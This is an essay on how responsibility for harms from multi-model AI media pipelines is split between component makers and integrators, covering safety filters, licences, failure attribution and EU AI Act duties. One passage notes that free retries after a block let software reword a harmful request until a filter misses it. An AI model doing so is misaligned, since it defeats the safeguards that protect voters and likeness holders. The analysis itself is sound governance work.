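Instructions can be as hard to see as risks. A language model receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that takes precedence over what the user types. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how several firms can add to these instructions. The model's developer writes the first layer, the company building an application adds its own, and other developers may add more. Most of them see only what they wrote, and the user may see none of it.

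Neumann and colleagues tested whether the position of an instruction matters, using six commercial language models and descriptions of 50 demographic groups. They put the same information, such as that the reader was a Christian, in either the system prompt or the user's message, then asked the model to describe another group. All six models showed more bias in their descriptions when the information was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater in larger models. In a second experiment, the models ranked groups for resource allocation, and system prompts could also move these rankings further from the baseline.

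The study doesn't measure what happens when two firms' instructions conflict, because Neumann and colleagues could not see or change the developers' prompts. It still matters for orchestration, because a language model often writes the script. If an agency adds "the audience is elderly" to the standing instructions, the script may change in ways nobody at the agency intended. The integrator would see the finished script but not every instruction that shaped it.

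### The argument for the integrator

The case for placing the duty on the integrator starts from what the orchestrating layer can see and do:

1. A firm has a duty to prevent a serious harm if it can foresee that kind of harm and stop it at a reasonable cost.
2. To foresee a composed harm, someone has to see the parts together. To stop it, someone has to control whether and how they are joined.
3. During production, only the orchestrating layer has both.
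4. The integrator builds or runs that layer, so it has a duty to prevent composed harm.

Ordinary safety engineering supports the first premise. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, this includes the road layout, the speed limit and the weather. For a video, the context would include the claim it makes, the audience and the date.

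Writers disagree over how much anyone can foresee. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who proposes that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the system works. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that a firm needs to foresee only the kind of harm, and that an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. They are promoting their own system for registering and controlling AI agents, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Still, their view seems right for media pipelines. An integrator can easily predict that somebody will ask for a false notice about an election, even though it can't predict a false notice about Northgate.

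The third premise holds only for some products. If the integrator sells software that customers run on their own computers, it sees nothing during production, and its duty is limited to how it designs the software. The professional user can also see the finished work and decide not to release it, so the user has a duty too. That doesn't remove the integrator's duty, especially when the user is the one trying to deceive.

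The conclusion is still too demanding if it requires the integrator to understand every model it uses. Many integrators are small, and *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) quotes a British government assessment that smaller firms will have fewer resources to work out whether the models they use comply with changes to the law. That assessment concerns copyright, but a three-person company would have just as much trouble auditing a video model for safety. It often can't get access to the weights or training data, however much it is willing to spend.

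Seeing all the parts also doesn't guarantee that anyone will recognise the harm. PerceptGuard, the best guard in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, missed about one harmful request in seven. No guard can determine from the Northgate video alone whether the school was open.

These objections weaken a duty to succeed more than a duty to take care. A small integrator can't reasonably be expected to find a weakness inside someone else's model, but it can test what its assembled product does without inspecting any weights. It can also stop when a model refuses a request on safety grounds, ask users for the source of an election notice, and decline subjects it can't check. If it lacks the resources for any of these, it can offer a narrower product, such as one that makes only product adverts from approved templates.

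### The argument for the component maker

A different approach, from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to place the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. As Pardolesi and Tassone explain in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, he aimed to reduce the total of three costs: injuries and avoiding them, spreading the risk (through insurance, for example), and administering the system.

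This differs from the usual test for carelessness, the Learned Hand test, named after an American judge. Under that test, a party is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm, or B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Calabresi and Hirschoff compared this test with their own proposal and preferred strict liability, which does not depend on fault. A firm can be the cheapest cost avoider without deserving any blame.

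Calabresi's idea is about who should bear the cost. Turning it into an argument about who should prevent the harm takes a few more steps:

1. The duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it effectively at the lowest total cost.
2. Some harms are already complete in the output of one model, such as a forged notice or an unauthorised copy of a voice.
3. The maker can repair its model or service once and protect every product that relies on it, whereas each integrator would have to build its own protection.
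4. The maker can therefore usually prevent these harms most cheaply, so the duty falls on the maker.

Invented figures illustrate the third premise. If a maker could add a consent check to its voice service for $500,000, and 300 integrators would each have to spend $10,000 to do the same, adding it once would save $2.5 million. It would also protect the customers of integrators that would never have added a check themselves. Similarly, Cobbe and colleagues point out that if a facial recognition service works badly for some groups, every application that relies on it inherits the fault.

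The conclusion has some academic support. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites studies which find that AI developers tend to be the least-cost avoiders. Those studies find that a firm operating the system can do less to reduce harm as the model becomes more autonomous or as the developer's information advantage grows. But the paper is about catastrophic accidents and uses nuclear power as a precedent. An integrator that assembles an advert from 40 separate calls has far more control over the result than an operator who only switches on an autonomous system.

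The calculation also has to include the legitimate work that a precaution prevents. In the voice example, the single repair would no longer be worthwhile if it stopped honest users from doing work they value at more than $2.5 million. Or suppose an image model receives 50,000 requests a year for pictures of polling stations, and 50 of the pictures end up in misleading videos. Blocking every such request would stop 999 harmless pictures for each harmful one. The model's maker can't do much better, because the harmful and harmless requests look the same.

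### Is safety a property of a model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described this difficulty as a general one in an essay for AI Snake Oil. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that safety questions usually have no answer until someone specifies where and how people will use the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that persuades someone to open a dangerous link. The email itself may be ordinary, because the danger lies in the web page behind the link, which the language model is never shown. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write all emails. They also consider disinformation, where a user could ask a model for an accurate summary of the news and then add the misleading context separately. They cite research on social media finding that true but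 misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did.

The claim is convincing for composed harm, such as when someone adds the misleading context separately, but it is weaker elsewhere. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content, including sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that models should refuse to make it. They also exclude the reproduction of memorised copyrighted material from their claim.

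Sexual images of adults made without consent are a harder case. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed these as an exception too, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model lacks the context to determine whether the person agreed. They still think it worthwhile for a maker to block all nude images, because society loses much less from this than from blocking all emails. So even when a maker lacks context, whether it should block something depends on how much legitimate work it would also have to block.

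How much context a model receives also depends on how the integrator divides the job, and sometimes a single prompt contains the whole harm. In Ye and colleagues' tests of image models, for example, each prompt contained the complete false claim, so the models' makers could not blame missing context.

The company that makes a model can be partly responsible for safety even if safety is rarely a property of the model itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into a model, since an investigator can look at hundreds of requests from one account. They want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also say that developers should, on moral grounds, bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones.

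*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, sensibly argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use. But this position leaves open which measures belong where.

### The argument for a shared duty

If each firm knows something that the other doesn't, perhaps neither should carry the duty alone:

1. Preventing some harms requires both the maker's knowledge of its model and the integrator's knowledge of the job.
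2. Neither firm can obtain the other's information at a reasonable cost unless the other provides it.
3. Firms that profit from a joint product should share the information needed to make it safe.
4. Each firm therefore has a duty to pass on what it knows and to act on what it receives.

If a video model's filter blocks a clip, the model's maker knows why, while the integrator may know that two other models have already refused requests on the same job. Either fact might mean little on its own, but together they could justify stopping the job.

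*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes that the developer of a language model and the company offering a product based on it should be jointly liable for some risks, such as users deliberately feeding biased data into a system that learns from them. A developer can't retrain its model after every complaint, so many fixes depend on both firms. Joint liability would encourage them to cooperate.

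The third premise is the most open to dispute. A maker that published exactly how its filter works would help people get past it, and an integrator may have promised to keep a client's unreleased campaign secret. These are good reasons for the firms to limit what they share, but not to share nothing, because a short message such as "blocked for safety, do not retry" reveals very little.

A more serious worry is that nobody will perform a duty that everyone shares. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in AI supply chains, in which each participant can plausibly blame another. *No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine categories of conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved. They include responsibility spread across the teams of one organisation and responsibility spread across a supply chain. Widder and Nafus's interviews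 suggest that this happens because each developer sincerely believes the next person will deal with the problem.

Sharing responsibility can even make protection worse. Suppose a single firm, knowing that nobody else will check, catches 90% of harmful items. If two firms share the job, each might rely on the other and relax its threshold until it catches only 60%. Even if their errors are independent, the two checks together would catch only 84% (1 − 0.4 × 0.4).

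The remedy is to give each firm its own tasks. The maker could be required to test its model for known misuses, give a reason when it refuses a request and repair faults that customers report. The integrator could be required to test the assembled product, stop when a model refuses a request on safety grounds and keep records. Reed and colleagues want to divide responsibility by each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping one firm primarily responsible, which in their case is the regulated business that uses the AI. In a pipeline, the integrator is the natural choice to hold primary responsibility for composed harm, since any task not assigned to another firm will probably concern how the parts are combined.

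### Three test cases

The Northgate video is the strongest case for making the integrator responsible. Any change to the image model or the speech model that would help would also interfere with ordinary work, while the integrator has all three parts and can question the user.

The maker of the language model may be an exception among the component makers. If its model wrote the whole script, the model processed the complete message, and its safeguards could have treated an unsourced election notice with caution. The maker usually can't question the user directly, because its customer is the integrator, but it could refuse the request or ask the integrator's software for a source. In this case the two duties complement each other and overlap little.

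If the user knew that the notice was false, most of the blame belongs to the user, whatever the two firms did. If the user had instead sincerely relied on an old notice, and the integrator had asked a sensible question and received an honest answer, some voters might still stay at home, but nobody would deserve much blame. The integrator would still be responsible in other senses, because it would owe an explanation and have a duty to help correct the mistake once it found out.

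With a cloned voice, the case for holding the component maker responsible is stronger. The speech model's output is already a wrongful copy of the mayor's voice. The company running the model can ask for evidence that the mayor agreed, even though the model itself can't establish this. Requiring the speaker to read a text live takes an honest user perhaps a minute, and one good check would protect the mayor in every product that uses the service.

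The integrator must still do two things that the maker can't: keep its software from declaring consent automatically, and use the voice only in ways the speaker agreed to.

Other parties can also have duties. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions that the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice. A regulator can therefore hold a firm accountable for delivering generated speech, even if the firm is far removed from the speech model.

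The third case is a pipeline built entirely on downloaded weights. The integrator has more control than in the other two cases, and the models' makers can't see how the pipeline is used. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* proposes that liability for an open model should lie first with the deployer who adapts it for a particular purpose. The same reasoning supports giving the integrator a stronger duty to prevent harm.

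Open weights also change the argument about who can prevent harm most easily. A maker can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so one repair no longer protects every product. Its best chance to prevent harm is before release, when it can filter the training data, test for serious misuse and decide whether to publish the weights. This matters most for harms that a single output can cause by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor report that, compared with existing tools, open models add a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent but little risk in one area of cybersecurity. The maker of an open image model therefore has a heavy duty before release, even though it can't monitor users afterwards.

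This arrangement is also the hardest on small integrators, because no company further up the chain filters anything. If they rent the open models from a hosting service, the service sees the requests and can take over many of the maker's tasks. If they run the models themselves, they are free to change them, but they have to do those tasks or accept a narrower product.

### Finding the faulty step afterwards

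A duty to explain a failure is of little use if nobody can find out what went wrong. Researchers have started to test whether software can locate the fault by reading the log of a failed run, a task they call failure attribution.

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) formally defines the task. The log is a series of outputs, H = (h₁, h₂, …, hₙ), each from one agent. The software has to guess the mistake step, e, which is the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of cases in which the software picks the right step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it picks any step by the right agent.

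Suppose a script-writing agent acts at steps 2, 9 and 15 in the production of a kettle advert, and at step 9 it writes that the kettle boils in 20 seconds when the real figure is 120. If the software picks step 15, it has the right agent but the wrong step. *DCFA* (2026) defines the target slightly differently, as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. Here both definitions point to step 9, even though the audience hears the error only later, in the voice-over.

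The newest results suggest that software is better at finding which agent caused a failure than at finding the step where it went wrong. In October, *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reported a new method with the best step accuracy on both parts of Who&When, a standard test made up of failed runs. Yet for every method compared, step accuracy was markedly lower than agent accuracy. The new method's results across logs of different lengths also showed a trade-off between finding the exact step and finding the agent.

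Long logs are a particular problem for media pipelines, which may make dozens of calls for one short advert. *DCFA*, from September, found that existing methods rely heavily on a language model's own reasoning and get worse on long logs. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), an overview from August, calls the step accuracy of even the leading models on Who&When "miserable". The test's creators had tried giving the model the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly halving it to narrow the search.

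*RecordRoute* (November 2026) lists well over a dozen papers on tracing agent failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes one promising approach, AgentRx. A language model first writes rules that a correct run should satisfy, and the software checks every step against them. A second model then looks for the fault in the list of violations, which is easier than reading the raw log. An integrator could add its own rules, such as "never rewrite a prompt after a safety refusal".

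Identifying the agent that made a mistake may not show which firm is responsible. An agent in these tests is a role in the software, and several roles may use the same company's language model. The fault could also lie in the integrator's instructions to that model. The same overview mentions a study of more than 1,600 logs, which found that poor coordination and poor system design did as much damage as errors by individual models. In those cases, naming the agent that made the visible mistake could direct the complaint to the wrong company.

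Composed harm poses a deeper problem because there may be no mistake to find. Every step in the Northgate video could have followed its instructions. Changing any one of the picture, voice or caption would have prevented the harm, so a search for the earliest correctable step might select whichever part the software made first. The tests also start from runs that gave a wrong answer, but a misleading video may be exactly what the user ordered, and nothing in the log would mark it as a failure.

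Good records are therefore a better basis for an explanation than a guess made afterwards. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* recommends recording relevant information throughout the process, including the human decisions. For a pipeline, that would mean keeping the brief, each prompt before and after rewriting, the version of every model, and every refusal with its reason. An investigator could then correct a suspected step and run the rest again. The result would not always be clear, since a generative model may produce something different the second time, and the maker of a hosted model may have changed it since.

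## How licences, contracts and settings pass duties along

Records can show what each firm did, but an investigator also needs to know what each firm had agreed to do. Component makers settle much of this in advance through licences, contracts and software settings, often by requiring or allowing the integrator to handle part of the safety work.

A company can delegate a task without giving up responsibility for it. Suppose a speech company asks an integrator to collect each speaker's consent. The company still supervises the task if it explains what counts as consent, checks a sample of the recordings and cuts off integrators that cheat. If it only adds a clause making the integrator responsible for consent, it protects itself without making Northgate's mayor any safer.

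Contracts usually mix the two. Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX models, is a good example because it publishes detailed terms for both downloaded models and its API.

### Usage policies

Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who uses its models. It prohibits content likely to mislead voters, as well as false depictions of events that would deceive a reasonable viewer, unless the user discloses this appropriately. Users must also leave the models' machine-readable marks in place.

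The policy covers what people do with a picture as well as how they make it. An integrator that knowingly put a FLUX picture of Northgate Primary School into the false election video would break the policy, even though the picture is harmless on its own. But Black Forest Labs would be unlikely to notice the breach, because it would receive only a request for a picture of a school.

Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026) extend these rules to the integrator's customers. The integrator must bind its users to terms that protect Black Forest Labs at least as well as the company's own, and must immediately cut off any user it knows to be breaking them. It must also guarantee that every identifiable person has given documented consent to both the use of their likeness as an input and the intended use of the result. Black Forest Labs relies on the integrator's word for this, but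 the requirement is stricter than a typical voice-cloning check, which doesn't cover the clone's intended use.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX API Service Terms* (2026), which apply outside the EU, also require integrators to screen what their users submit. The company runs filters on its API, but its EU terms state that it has no obligation to screen anything in advance.

These terms don't always suit orchestration. The API terms forbid integrators from using "API call chaining" to get around limits such as the maximum video length. Read literally, this could rule out joining several short clips into one advert, although the company also sells a mode that continues an existing clip.

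### Licences that require filtering

When an integrator downloads a FLUX model, Black Forest Labs can no longer filter anything itself. Its *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026) therefore give the integrator a choice between running filters that prevent unlawful or infringing content and ensuring that outputs are reviewed for such content before anyone distributes them. *FLUX.2-klein-9B / LICENSE.md*, the company's licence for a smaller downloadable model, offers the same choice.

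The clause sets no minimum recall for the filter and doesn't specify who does the review. It also applies to the model's own outputs, so the maker of the kettle advert could comply by reviewing the four stills without watching the finished film.

Black Forest Labs does not guarantee that its model will work with the integrator's filter. It can require the integrator to use filters that the company provides or endorses, as long as the requirement is reasonable. Black Forest Labs' *Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2025), the version for customers elsewhere, omits the word "reasonable".

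### Adjustable filters

Integrators that use an API can often adjust the maker's filters. OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation* describes a standard setting and a less restrictive one. In its API documentation, Black Forest Labs describes a "safety tolerance" scale on which 0 is the strictest.

Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* (2026) lets integrators choose whether people of all ages, adults only or nobody may appear in the output. A separate setting for celebrities has no effect if the integrator has already excluded all people.

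| Setting | Permitted values | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI image models: moderation | "auto" or "low" | "auto" |
| FLUX 3 video: safety tolerance | 0 to 4 | 2 |
| FLUX.2 images and several editing tools: safety tolerance | 0 to 5 | 2 |
| FLUX.1 images: safety tolerance | 0 to 6 | 2 |
| Google images: people | All ages, adults only or none | The model decides |
| Google images: celebrities | Allowed or not allowed | Allowed |

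NVIDIA hosts FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model made by Black Forest Labs, and reproduces the developer's account of its safeguards. According to that account, integrators using Black Forest Labs' own API can adjust some filters, such as the one for gore, but not those for child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent. This division seems sensible, because no integrator has a legitimate use for the last two kinds of image, whereas a horror studio may need gore and knows its audience better than Black Forest Labs does.

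Integrators have a strong reason to loosen the adjustable filters, because a false-positive rate of 2% per call would interrupt more than half of harmless 40-call jobs. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (2026) suggests raising the tolerance if the filter flags content that suits the customer's purpose. Neither this help page nor OpenAI's guide tells integrators who loosen a filter to check the finished work more carefully.

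Stricter settings would probably not have stopped the Northgate video. Both companies give violence, sexual content and self-harm as example categories, and a picture of a school with a sign by the door involves none of these.

Upgrading a model can also change an integrator's policy if the new version has a different default setting. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists the defaults for Imagen, Google's older family of image models. Imagen 4 allowed images of people of all ages by default, while most other versions allowed only adults. An integrator that upgraded from one of those versions and kept the default could therefore have started producing pictures of children unintentionally.

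The settings for two component models can conflict too. In *Veo 3.1 image-to-video blocks wholesome commercial storyboard*, a developer reports that Google's image model drew scenes for an advert but Veo refused to animate them. Removing every mention of children from the prompt didn't help, because the picture itself triggered the block. This is one customer's account, but it fits Google Cloud's documentation of one of the error codes the developer received. Veo rejects requests to depict children unless the integrator has allowed all ages and Google has approved the project.

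According to a reply to matstops in *VEO 3.1 safety reasons explanation*, Veo 3 and 3.1 accept only the adults-only setting in the EU, Britain, Switzerland, the Middle East and North Africa.

After a block, both OpenAI and Black Forest Labs tell the integrator's software whether the request or the result caused it, and give a broad category. OpenAI withholds its internal scores and advises integrators not to retry automatically without changing the request. Black Forest Labs suggests using the reasons to adjust the request, and doesn't charge for blocked requests. This is fair to an honest customer who worded a prompt badly, but it also lets software keep rewording a harmful request at no charge until the filter misses it.

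### Filters at hosting services

A hosting service can add another set of choices. According to Replicate's *Safety checking*, the service turns on the FLUX safety checker for website users but lets API customers switch it off, for example to use their own.

The company each::labs offers many models through one interface, but its safety-checker setting works with only some of them. The others "quietly ignore" it, according to each::labs' *NSFW content*. The company applies its own child-safety rules but adds no general filter for sexual content. If an orchestrating layer switched video models halfway through a job, the setting could therefore stop working, with no error message to alert the integrator.

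### User identifiers and suspension

An integrator can send a component maker a safety identifier, a code that stands for one user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends hashing the user's username or email address, which converts it into a string that doesn't directly reveal the original. OpenAI can then link suspicious requests to one user without receiving a name. The identifier is optional in OpenAI's *Create image*, the technical reference for its image models.

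OpenAI gives integrators a good reason to send an identifier for each user. OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains that an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests to the language model GPT-5 gets a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. When OpenAI is confident that an identified user has broken its rules, it can block only that user, though it currently has no way to lift the block.

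The same problem arises at a gateway, a service that passes requests on to many makers. OpenRouter's *User tracking* warns that users without identifiers all appear to the maker as a single user, so a block caused by one of them can affect the integrator's whole account.

Identifiers make suspension fairer, but they do little about composed harm. Even if the image company and the speech company in the Northgate case received the same identifier, neither would know about the other's request unless they shared their records. Blocking an identifier also works only if the integrator stops the same person from opening another account.

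Black Forest Labs has committed to limiting any suspension of an EU customer to the users, services or content responsible, giving notice and reasons where it reasonably can, and restoring access once the problem ends. A small integrator that depends on one model needs this protection, because a mistaken suspension could put it out of business.

### Promises to cover legal claims

An indemnity is a promise to pay another party's costs if a third party brings a claim. Under Black Forest Labs' EU terms, the integrator makes this promise to the company. If Northgate's council sued Black Forest Labs over the election video, the integrator would pay the company's legal fees and any damages. The promise also covers claims by the integrator's users. Black Forest Labs has to notify the integrator of the claim and let the integrator run the defence.

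The integrator gets much less in return. Black Forest Labs guarantees that its models will perform broadly as documented, but the guarantee excludes faults caused by combining them with outside products the company hasn't approved. Almost every job in a pipeline combines products from several firms.

The company also caps its liability for ordinary carelessness at the fees the integrator paid in the previous six months. An integrator that spends €2,000 a month could recover at most €12,000. The cap doesn't apply to deliberate harm, gross negligence or physical injury caused by negligence. Some of the other terms may be unenforceable, because German law governs the contract and restricts unfair standard terms even between businesses.

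Some component makers do offer integrators limited legal protection. In its 2025 service terms, OpenAI agreed to cover claims that an API customer's output infringed someone's intellectual property. The promise did not apply if the customer had disabled or ignored safety features, or if the claim arose from output that the customer had modified or combined with other suppliers' products. An orchestrating layer routinely modifies and combines outputs, so an integrator could easily lose this protection.

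An indemnity settles only which firm pays in the end. Voters in Northgate never signed these contracts, so the contracts can't take away any legal claim they have. An indemnity is also worth only what the firm behind it can pay, and a three-person integrator might go bankrupt before it finished paying for one large case.

### Products that offer other firms' models

Adobe's Firefly app offers models from Google, OpenAI, Black Forest Labs and others alongside Adobe's own. When Adobe introduced these partner models in 2025, some of its assurances applied whichever model customers chose. It said that nobody would train generative models on customers' work, and it attached a record to each output showing which model had made it.

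Adobe offers eligible business customers an indemnity against copyright claims over outputs from its own Firefly models, which it says it trained on licensed and public-domain material. The indemnity didn't cover outputs from partner models, so a customer could lose this protection by picking a partner's model from the menu in the same app.

Other companies make similar distinctions. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* (2025) set separate conditions for commercial use of FLUX on Invoke's image platform, on top of the customer's main agreement. NVIDIA attaches a notice to the FLUX models it hosts stating that it neither owns nor developed them. When Black Forest Labs is the host, its EU terms likewise disclaim responsibility for any third-party products customers reach through its services.

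An integrator that has promised to cover claims against Black Forest Labs could ask its own users to cover them. The cost would then fall on the user, who usually knows least about the model and can't repair it. That would nearly reverse Calabresi's proposal to place costs on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Making the user pay would make sense if they deliberately caused the harm, but much less if a fault in the model caused it.

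### What component makers have to tell integrators

In the EU, duties between these firms come from legislation as well as contracts. Article 53 of the AI Act requires makers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that intend to build the models into their own systems. A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Commission's guidelines generally count models that generate pictures or video from text as general-purpose if their training took more than 10^23 calculations, so some smaller component models fall outside the rule.

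The duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Makers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The documentation must help integrators understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own legal duties. An annex to the Act lists the minimum contents, including the intended tasks, the usage policy, technical instructions and information about the training data. Makers can still protect trade secrets.

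An integrator that wants to prevent composed harm needs more than this minimum:

| What the integrator needs | What the Act requires | What some makers do now |
|---|---|---|
| Tested uses | Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | OpenAI publishes test results, but for single pictures |
| Known failures | Enough to understand the model's limitations | Black Forest Labs describes risks in its FLUX.2 model card |
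| Active filters | No specific entry | OpenAI and Black Forest Labs document the settings and report blocks |
| Notice of changes | Documentation kept up to date | Black Forest Labs reserves the right to change its services without notice |

The European Open Source AI Index (2026) lists further gaps in the documentation for FLUX.2. It found a model card, but no scientific paper and no data sheet describing the training material. However, the index covers only what a company publishes, and Article 53 allows a maker to give documents to integrators privately.

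Notice of changes matters because safety tests go out of date. If an integrator tests its pipeline in March and the maker loosens a filter in April, the results may no longer hold, even if the integrator has changed nothing. OpenAI lets customers choose a dated version of an image model, which reduces this risk, although the filters around that version could still change. OpenAI also retired DALL-E 3 in May 2026 and GPT Image 1 in October, so an integrator using either had to find a replacement and ought to have repeated its tests.

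The Act also exempts models from this duty if they have a free and open-source licence and their makers publish the weights and certain technical information, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A non-commercial licence like the one for FLUX.2 [dev] would probably not qualify. The exemption exists because anyone can inspect an open model, but the weights don't show which tests the maker ran or which failures it found, and a small integrator may not be able to work these out for itself.

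### Grok and FLUX.1

In August 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI added image generation to its chatbot Grok on the social network X, using Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1. Users soon posted realistic fake pictures of politicians, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and pictures of copyrighted characters in violent scenes. Competing products blocked many such requests. In December 2024, xAI replaced FLUX.1 with its own image model, Aurora.

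The episode shows how much the integrator's rules can matter, since other companies offered FLUX models with a safety checker switched on. xAI had most of what an integrator needs to do safety work well. It could see its users' requests and the finished pictures, it had skilled engineers, and its sister company ran the platform where the pictures appeared. But it had a commercial incentive not to do that work, because it had promoted Grok as a chatbot that would answer questions others refused.

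Black Forest Labs also bears some responsibility, because it chose its customer and supplied a model that could draw recognisable politicians. The two firms have not published their contract, so outsiders can't tell whether Black Forest Labs required filters but didn't enforce this, or never required them. If it did require them, it could easily have checked that xAI complied, because the pictures were public.

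### When delegation works

Delegation works best when the integrator can see the problem, has the skill to deal with it and loses something if it fails. The horror studio that adjusts a gore filter meets all three conditions because it watches its own films, understands the genre and will lose viewers if it misjudges them. It would be a poor judge of whether a cloned voice is genuine if it has never met the speaker.

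Composed harm usually meets the first condition, since the integrator has all the parts. Skill varies more, and a component maker that passes the duty to filter to a small firm may also need to supply a guard model or test prompts. Incentives are the weakest point, because a voter who stays at home after watching the Northgate video isn't the integrator's customer and so can't respond by switching to a competitor.

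A contract can create an incentive, but only if the maker enforces it. Suppose a filter costs an integrator €5,000 a year, and losing the licence would cost it €50,000. An integrator that cared only about money would install the filter only if it thought the chance of losing the licence without it was above 10% a year. An indemnity adds to the incentive, but not much if the integrator expects that nobody will trace the harm back to it.

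Black Forest Labs' terms give it little information it can use to enforce the filtering clause. Integrators that host FLUX themselves must report usage data, such as the number of images they make, and the company can send an accountant to check that they have paid the right fees. But the terms include no equivalent right to inspect their filters. A component maker could add such a right without seeing any customer's work, for example by asking integrators to run a standard set of test prompts twice a year and report the results.

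Enforcement is harder still when the weights are public. A person who wants to download FLUX.1 [dev] shares contact details and clicks "Agree", according to Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev]*. The company then has a name, which may be false, and cannot see how the person uses the model. Black Forest Labs released another version, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that places no limits on what people use the model for. That licence does not require an integrator that builds on this version to filter.

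A maker of open weights can still make safe use the default. Black Forest Labs includes filters for illegal and infringing content in the software it publishes with FLUX.1 Kontext [dev]. Anyone determined to misuse the model can delete the filters, but an honest integrator with no safety team starts with working ones and has to choose to remove them.

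## Who must mark and label composite media in the EU

Component makers and integrators negotiate by contract who handles most safety tasks. But EU law determines how they divide the task of telling people that AI made or altered what they see and hear.

Article 50 of the AI Act divides marking and labelling duties between providers and deployers. The provider of a generative system must mark its outputs with machine-readable signs and give people a way to detect them. The deployer, who uses the system professionally, must label deepfakes with a notice that people can see or hear without special software. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest,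 unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking. Deployers got no extra time to start labelling. Nobody has to mark or label older pictures, sound or video, so an advert generated in July needs neither a mark nor a label.

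The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a firm's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two applies. An integrator with a turnover of €400,000 therefore risks a fine of at most €12,000, while a company with a turnover of €10 billion risks up to €300 million.

Article 50 is short and doesn't mention pipelines. The details come from guidelines in the European Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), dated 20 July. The guidelines are now available in 23 languages on the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

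### Systems and bare models

Article 50 applies to systems, not to models on their own. A company that only publishes the weights of an image model has no marking duty under it, although the European Commission encourages such companies to build marking into their models. An integrator that turns those weights into a product does have the duty, even if it releases the product under an open-source licence. It also has the duty if it is based outside the EU but people use the product's output there, unless that use was unforeseeable or unauthorised. (The documentation duty in Article 53, by contrast, falls on the makers of general-purpose models.)

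Many component makers supply more than a bare model. The guidelines treat a company as a provider if it offers an image generator that business customers can build into their own work without modifying it or adding components. A hosted image service with its own filters could fit this description, and its owner would then have to mark the pictures it supplies. How the description applies is less clear when another firm's software calls the service as one step among many.

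An integrator may rely on marks that a component maker has added, but it still has to show that they meet the Act's requirements. Suppose a video company watermarks its clips and the orchestrating layer crops them so heavily that no detector can find the watermark. The video company's test results wouldn't satisfy a regulator, because the tests covered the uncropped clips.

This division reflects the earlier moral arguments about each firm. The component maker can develop a watermark once for all its customers, and the integrator controls what happens to the watermark afterwards.

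Supervision is also divided between national authorities, which enforce most of Article 50, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI systems integrated into the largest platforms and search engines. It would therefore supervise marking in Google's Gemini app, while a national authority would usually supervise a small integrator that builds its product on Google's Veo. Anyone who believes a firm has broken the rules can complain to a national authority.

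### What the provider has to mark

When a pipeline generates composite media, the provider must mark only the final output. The European Commission exempts messages that only other software reads from marking. It also exempts outputs that stay within a closed production process, and gives film, animation, games and advertising as examples.

| Output of the kettle pipeline | Does it need a mark? | Reason |
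|---|---|---|
| Agents' prompts and criticisms to one another | No | Only software reads them |
| Stills used only to make clips | No | They stay inside the production process |
| A still that the agency also posts online | Yes | It has become a final output |
| A caption of a few words | Not separately | Short text is exempt, but the video that contains it is not |
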